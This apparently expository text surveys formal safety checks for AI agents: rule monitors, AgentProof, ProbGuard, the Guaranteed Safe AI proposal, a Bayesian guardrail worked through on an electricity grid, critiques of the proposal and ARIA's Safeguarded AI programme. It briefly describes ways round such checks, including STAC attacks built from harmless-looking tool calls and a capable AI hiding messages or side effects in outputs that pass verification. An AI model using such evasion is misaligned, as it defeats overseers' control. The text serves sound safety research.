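A sequence of permitted calls can have a result that nobody would have permitted. If a rule limits each transfer to 1,000 euros, an agent can still send 900 euros ten times. MonPoly can count earlier actions, and one rule in the study by Kekatos and colleagues flags the third change to a device within six hours. But someone has to foresee a pattern before they can write a rule for it. STAC attacks work because each call looks ordinary and no rule describes the combination.

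Permitted calls can also leave an agent unable to complete its task. Suppose a shop allows one change per order, and a customer wants a new delivery address and a different colour. An agent that changes the address first has broken no rule, but it can no longer change the colour. A single call with both changes would have worked. Agent-C checks that the agent can still satisfy the rules, which the agent could do here by stopping, but it doesn't check that the agent can still complete the task.

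Developers can check whole plans in advance if the agent follows a fixed workflow. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a program that represents such a workflow as a graph and examines every path through it. This takes less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% violated a policy that required human approval. Most agents, however, choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete graph to examine.

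Another system, ProbGuard, uses earlier runs to estimate how likely the agent is to break a rule later. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. Like a shield computed from an MDP, it depends on probabilities that can change, for example when a shop replaces its tools.

The verified systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, but large programming tasks may need hundreds. To check longer plans before an agent carries them out, a verifier would need to predict how people, tools and websites will respond to each action. The proposed Guaranteed Safe AI approach requires world models that make these predictions, including for open-ended tasks.

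## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Checking an agent's tool calls against written rules doesn't show what those calls will lead to. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose checking an AI system's outputs against a mathematical model of their consequences. They argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee that meets standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. The group of 17 includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Seshia and Wing.

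"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that testing is not enough to guarantee an AI system's safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions that may change. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably has a low failure rate, but that rate may rise if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

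### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal combines a safety specification, a world model, and a verifier. The world model predicts how the AI's outputs would affect the world. The verifier determines how well the system satisfies the specification in the world model, and ideally issues a proof certificate that others can check.

For each state s and action a, the world model m(s, a) gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. In an MDP each set has one member, while in an interval model it contains every distribution within the ranges. The specification assigns to each policy π and world model m a number

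ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1

such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies within permitted limits.

A program of a few hundred lines can check such a certificate. As with Pek's planner, the AI that produced the output doesn't have to be verified, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

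A specification must also have a highest possible value, so that an AI can satisfy it completely and then has no reason to do more. By contrast, a robot vacuum cleaner that must collect as much dirt as possible is never finished.

### From weak to strong

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
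|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Human judges assess safety | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Rules in English, interpreted by an AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formulas for limited properties | Tests with random variations |
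| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formulas in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Formulas written by AI, with every part audited by people | Search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
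| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a bound on what remains unchecked after a given time |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. Agent-C's rule about reading orders would be a level 3 specification, since people wrote it by hand for one limited property. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling the sensors rigorously and nearby people more loosely.

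A high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. If a network defines "harm" badly, people can still get hurt even when a level 10 proof shows that the AI avoids harm under that definition. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a capable AI optimises against it.

### One action on an electricity grid

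Suppose an AI manages a town's electricity grid. It proposes to switch off a gas generator for half an hour and rely on a battery and two cables that bring in power from outside. The action goes through the system as follows:

1. The world model describes the supply. Each cable carries 10 megawatts and fails during the half-hour with probability 0.01, independently of the other. The battery can supply 8 megawatts throughout.
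2. It also describes demand, which lies between 14 and 18 megawatts. The engineers don't know how likely each value is, so the model gives only the range.
3. The specification allows at most a 0.1% chance of a blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have such limits come from public deliberation.
4. The verifier calculates the risk for the worst demand in the range. With one working cable and the battery, the town has 18 megawatts, which is just enough. A blackout therefore requires both cables to fail, which has a probability of 0.01² = 0.0001, or 0.01%.
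5. The verifier issues a certificate, a small program checks it, and the generator goes off.
6. A monitor compares demand and supply with the model's predictions. If demand rises above 18 megawatts, a simple backup controller restarts the generator.

The calculation treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. It averages over cable failures, because their probabilities are known, and takes the worst case over demand:

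max over d from 14 to 18 of P(blackout | demand = d) ≤ 0.001

If demand could reach 19 megawatts, a single cable failure might cause a blackout. The worst-case risk would rise to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, and the verifier would reject the action.

The assumption that the cables fail independently matters just as much. If the engineers know only how often each cable fails, they have to allow for the possibility that both always fail together, for instance in storms. The risk is then 1%, and the verifier again rejects the action. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in a similar way, with a set of possible behaviours instead of a precise prediction.

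They also give a simple way to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The risk of an error adds up, as it did on the delivery robot's shortcut. Verifying short periods and renewing the certificate makes each proof easier but doesn't stop the risk from adding up. Someone also has to estimate ε, because its value can't be proved within the model.

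### A bound from competing theories

Engineers may be unsure which world model is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that considers many theories of the world. Each theory τ has a prior probability, which the guardrail updates to a posterior probability w(τ) as data arrive. Each theory also gives a probability h(τ) that the proposed action will cause harm. The main assumption is that one of the theories, τ\*, is true and has a prior above zero.

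The easier case is data that are independent and all come from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. The guardrail picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product w(τ) · h(τ), so it looks for a theory that is both plausible and alarming. Since the true theory's product can't be larger,

h(τ\*) ≤ h(τ̃) · w(τ̃) / w(τ\*)

If the theories make different predictions, the true one eventually becomes the most probable and stays so. The fraction w(τ̃)/w(τ\*) is then at most 1, so the real risk is no higher than h(τ̃). But the theorem doesn't establish how much data this takes.

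An agent's data are usually not independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. It may also never see the evidence that would separate two theories. If the AI never switches off the generator in a storm, it can't learn what would happen if it did. The true theory may therefore never become the most probable, but it is unlikely to become very improbable. Let w₀ be its prior and wₜ its posterior after t observations. If it gives the next observation z the probability p\*(z), and the average over all theories is p(z), then Bayes' rule gives

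wₜ₊₁ = wₜ · p\*(z) / p(z)

The expected value of 1/wₜ₊₁, with z drawn from the true theory, is

Σ p\*(z) · p(z) / (wₜ · p\*(z)) ≤ 1/wₜ

so 1/wₜ doesn't increase on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior therefore always stays above δw₀. In simplified form, the guardrail chooses a threshold α no higher than δw₀ and uses the worst theory above it:

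h(τ\*) ≤ max h(τ) over all theories with w(τ) ≥ α

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds at every step.

### Three theories about the grid

Suppose the engineers have three theories about what happens when the generator goes off. According to the first, the cables have separate faults. According to the second, storms break both at once. According to the third, the cables are close to overloading and will probably fail if they have to carry more. The theories also disagree about how often the grid should give a voltage warning:

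| | Separate faults | Storms | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a warning each evening | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Posterior after 1 warning in 10 evenings | 0.740 | 0.257 | 0.003 |
| Posterior after 2 warnings in 20 evenings | 0.806 | 0.194 | 0.0001 |
| Risk of a blackout from the action | 0.01% | 0.05% | 20% |

After ten evenings, the average risk over the three theories is about 0.08%, below the 0.1% limit. An AI that relied on this average would act, although one theory still predicts a 20% risk.

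With the rule for non-independent data, whether the guardrail permits the action depends on δ. The engineers don't know which theory is true, so they use the smallest prior, 0.1, as w₀. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.005. The overload theory falls below it and is excluded, the worst remaining risk is 0.05%, and the guardrail permits the action. For δ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.001, the overload theory is not excluded, and the guardrail blocks the action. After 20 evenings, it permits the action for either value of δ.

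The rule for independent data also blocks the action after 10 evenings, because the overload theory has the largest product. After 20 evenings, the storm theory has the largest product, so the guardrail permits the action.

Suppose all three theories are wrong. An intruder controls the battery and plans to disconnect it as soon as the town depends on it. The voltage warnings look the same as before, so the guardrail still calculates a risk of 0.05%, but a blackout is almost certain. Neither theorem applies if the true theory is missing. The bound could still happen to be high enough if a plausible theory overestimated the danger, but nobody can confirm this without knowing the true theory. The engineers could add a theory about intruders, but the evidence so far wouldn't count against it, so the guardrail might then block the action indefinitely.

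Computing the posteriors is another obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact calculation is usually infeasible, and suggest approximating the posteriors with neural networks or random sampling. These approximations can improve with more computation, but at any moment they may omit an important theory.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal, which she helped to write. She replies at length to Andrew Dickson, who argues that any guarantee will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a statement that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature.

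This is a good answer for the grid, since engineers can measure demand and leave a margin. Ammann also mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, which shows that simple models can be useful. But Ammann acknowledges that the simplification has no proven error bound, so the example doesn't show that such models can support a guarantee.

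Ammann's answer works less well for an agent that sends emails. A model that allows for every possible reply would include harmful ones, so the verifier would reject almost every email. Pek could narrow down what other drivers might do by assuming they obey traffic law, but email has no comparable rules. Ammann herself says the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

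Dickson also objects that a proof would need detailed measurements of the world's present state. He argues that predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating an entire body. Ammann replies that a guarantee can require less. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that none helps the virus enter. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, while the specification in the original proposal also covers toxic substances.

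In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another of the 17, suggests a simpler approach in which a biosafety board would approve a list of safe DNA sequences and a synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. This would answer Dickson for a single machine, because the proof requires no biology. The board would still have to judge each new sequence before researchers could make it. No board could draw up a similar list for an open-ended agent, because the same action may be safe in one situation and harmful in another.

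Dickson's third objection is that proofs about code don't carry over to physical systems. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but proved only that the program would run as designed, not that the craft would land safely. Ammann agrees that physical systems are much harder. She would use AI to help people write larger models, and monitors to hand control to a backup when observations contradict the model.

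The safe regions for aircraft and Pek's fail-safe trajectories rest on proofs about physical motion, although these hold only under stated assumptions about braking, climbing and other people. Dickson's objection is therefore too strong if it means that no such proof is possible for narrow physical systems. It is more convincing for an open-ended agent, because nobody has a comparable theory of how a company or a market will respond.

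He also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. In response, Ammann proposes pairing an advanced controller with a simple fallback, much like Pek's fail-safe trajectories, so that the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead. The design suits systems that can return to a safe state, which an agent may be unable to do after publishing a document or sending money.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

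Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, is a more sympathetic critic. He attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted and turned down an offer of co-authorship. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says that he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it.

He first points out that language models are far too large to verify, and that proofs treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would be irrelevant to the actual program. Ammann largely agrees about the size of the models, but says the proposal doesn't require proofs about them. Omohundro relies on a gatekeeper that requires a valid proof for each output, like the verifier in Kumar and Fallenstein's design. This settles the objection for narrow tasks, but an open-ended agent would need a proof for every email and every line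 of code, and nobody has a formal specification for most of these.

He also objects that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because developers now have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is real progress on a grid, where engineers can look up how often each cable fails. Listing dangers might still be a better use of time for an open-ended agent, because the assumptions would be too numerous or too vague to check.

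Hatfield-Dodds is also sceptical about using AI only as a tool that writes verified software. He expects such software to perform worse than machine learning at many tasks. He adds that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replies that people can get what they want from an AI that only accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs. He would use verified hardware and software to stop other AIs from doing damage, but concedes that this gets harder if models small enough to run on a phone are dangerous. His reply is adequate for a single power company, which controls its own software, but it doesn't work for AI in general unless everyone with a capable model accepts the restrictions.

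A capable AI could also hide a message or a harmful side effect in a solution that passes the check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Some mathematical problems have a unique solution. For requests that don't, such as a marketing plan, Ammann would settle for limiting how much information the AI's choice can convey.

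In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite the dangers of advanced AI to show that the proposal is important, but discuss its feasibility in closed, well-understood domains. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He also thinks that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if its guarantee were real. This is mistaken, since a monitor can reveal when the guarantee no longer applies. His complaint about scope is stronger. Many narrow applications, such as verified power grids and software, may together make society much harder to attack, as Ammann argues, but they wouldn't provide a guarantee for a general-purpose agent.

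### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, and runs until the end of 2027. According to Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

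ARIA has since changed course twice. It had planned to fund a dedicated team to train AI systems that could use the programme's verification tools, but it cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to the tools instead.

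ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes, and made cybersecurity its main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had worked on the hypothesis that dangerous AI "might not be made openly available", which ARIA now considers false. That supports Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about relying on restricted tools. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple, who remains as an adviser, told *The Guardian* that the science needed to make AI systems reliable probably won't arrive in time, so the next best thing is to limit the damage.

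The new plan has two parts. The first is a free set of tools that many AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs while people review the assumptions. Its modelling language is meant to handle known probabilities, Knightian uncertainty (where the probabilities are unknown), and systems that mix software, continuous motion and neural networks. A shared database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof.

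The plan relies on neural certificates for systems too complex for an ordinary proof. One kind works like a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases until the system reaches its target, as in a proof of liveness. An AI can search for such a function, and a much simpler program can check it.

The second part applies these methods to real systems. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA later invited one group of teams to build and verify critical components and another to attack them. A more recent version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

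An earlier American programme provides good evidence that verification can work here. Its verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained expert attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The cost of writing the proofs has been the main obstacle to verifying larger systems, and AI may reduce that cost. But a verified firewall, like the seL4 kernel, is only a component, so this work won't show whether an agent's choices are safe.

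Some of the earlier projects on physical systems continue. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. It is now working with companies to test AI that could make the delivery of medicines more reliable. Such a system comes closer to the original proposal because its decisions depend on suppliers, transport and demand, all of which can change.
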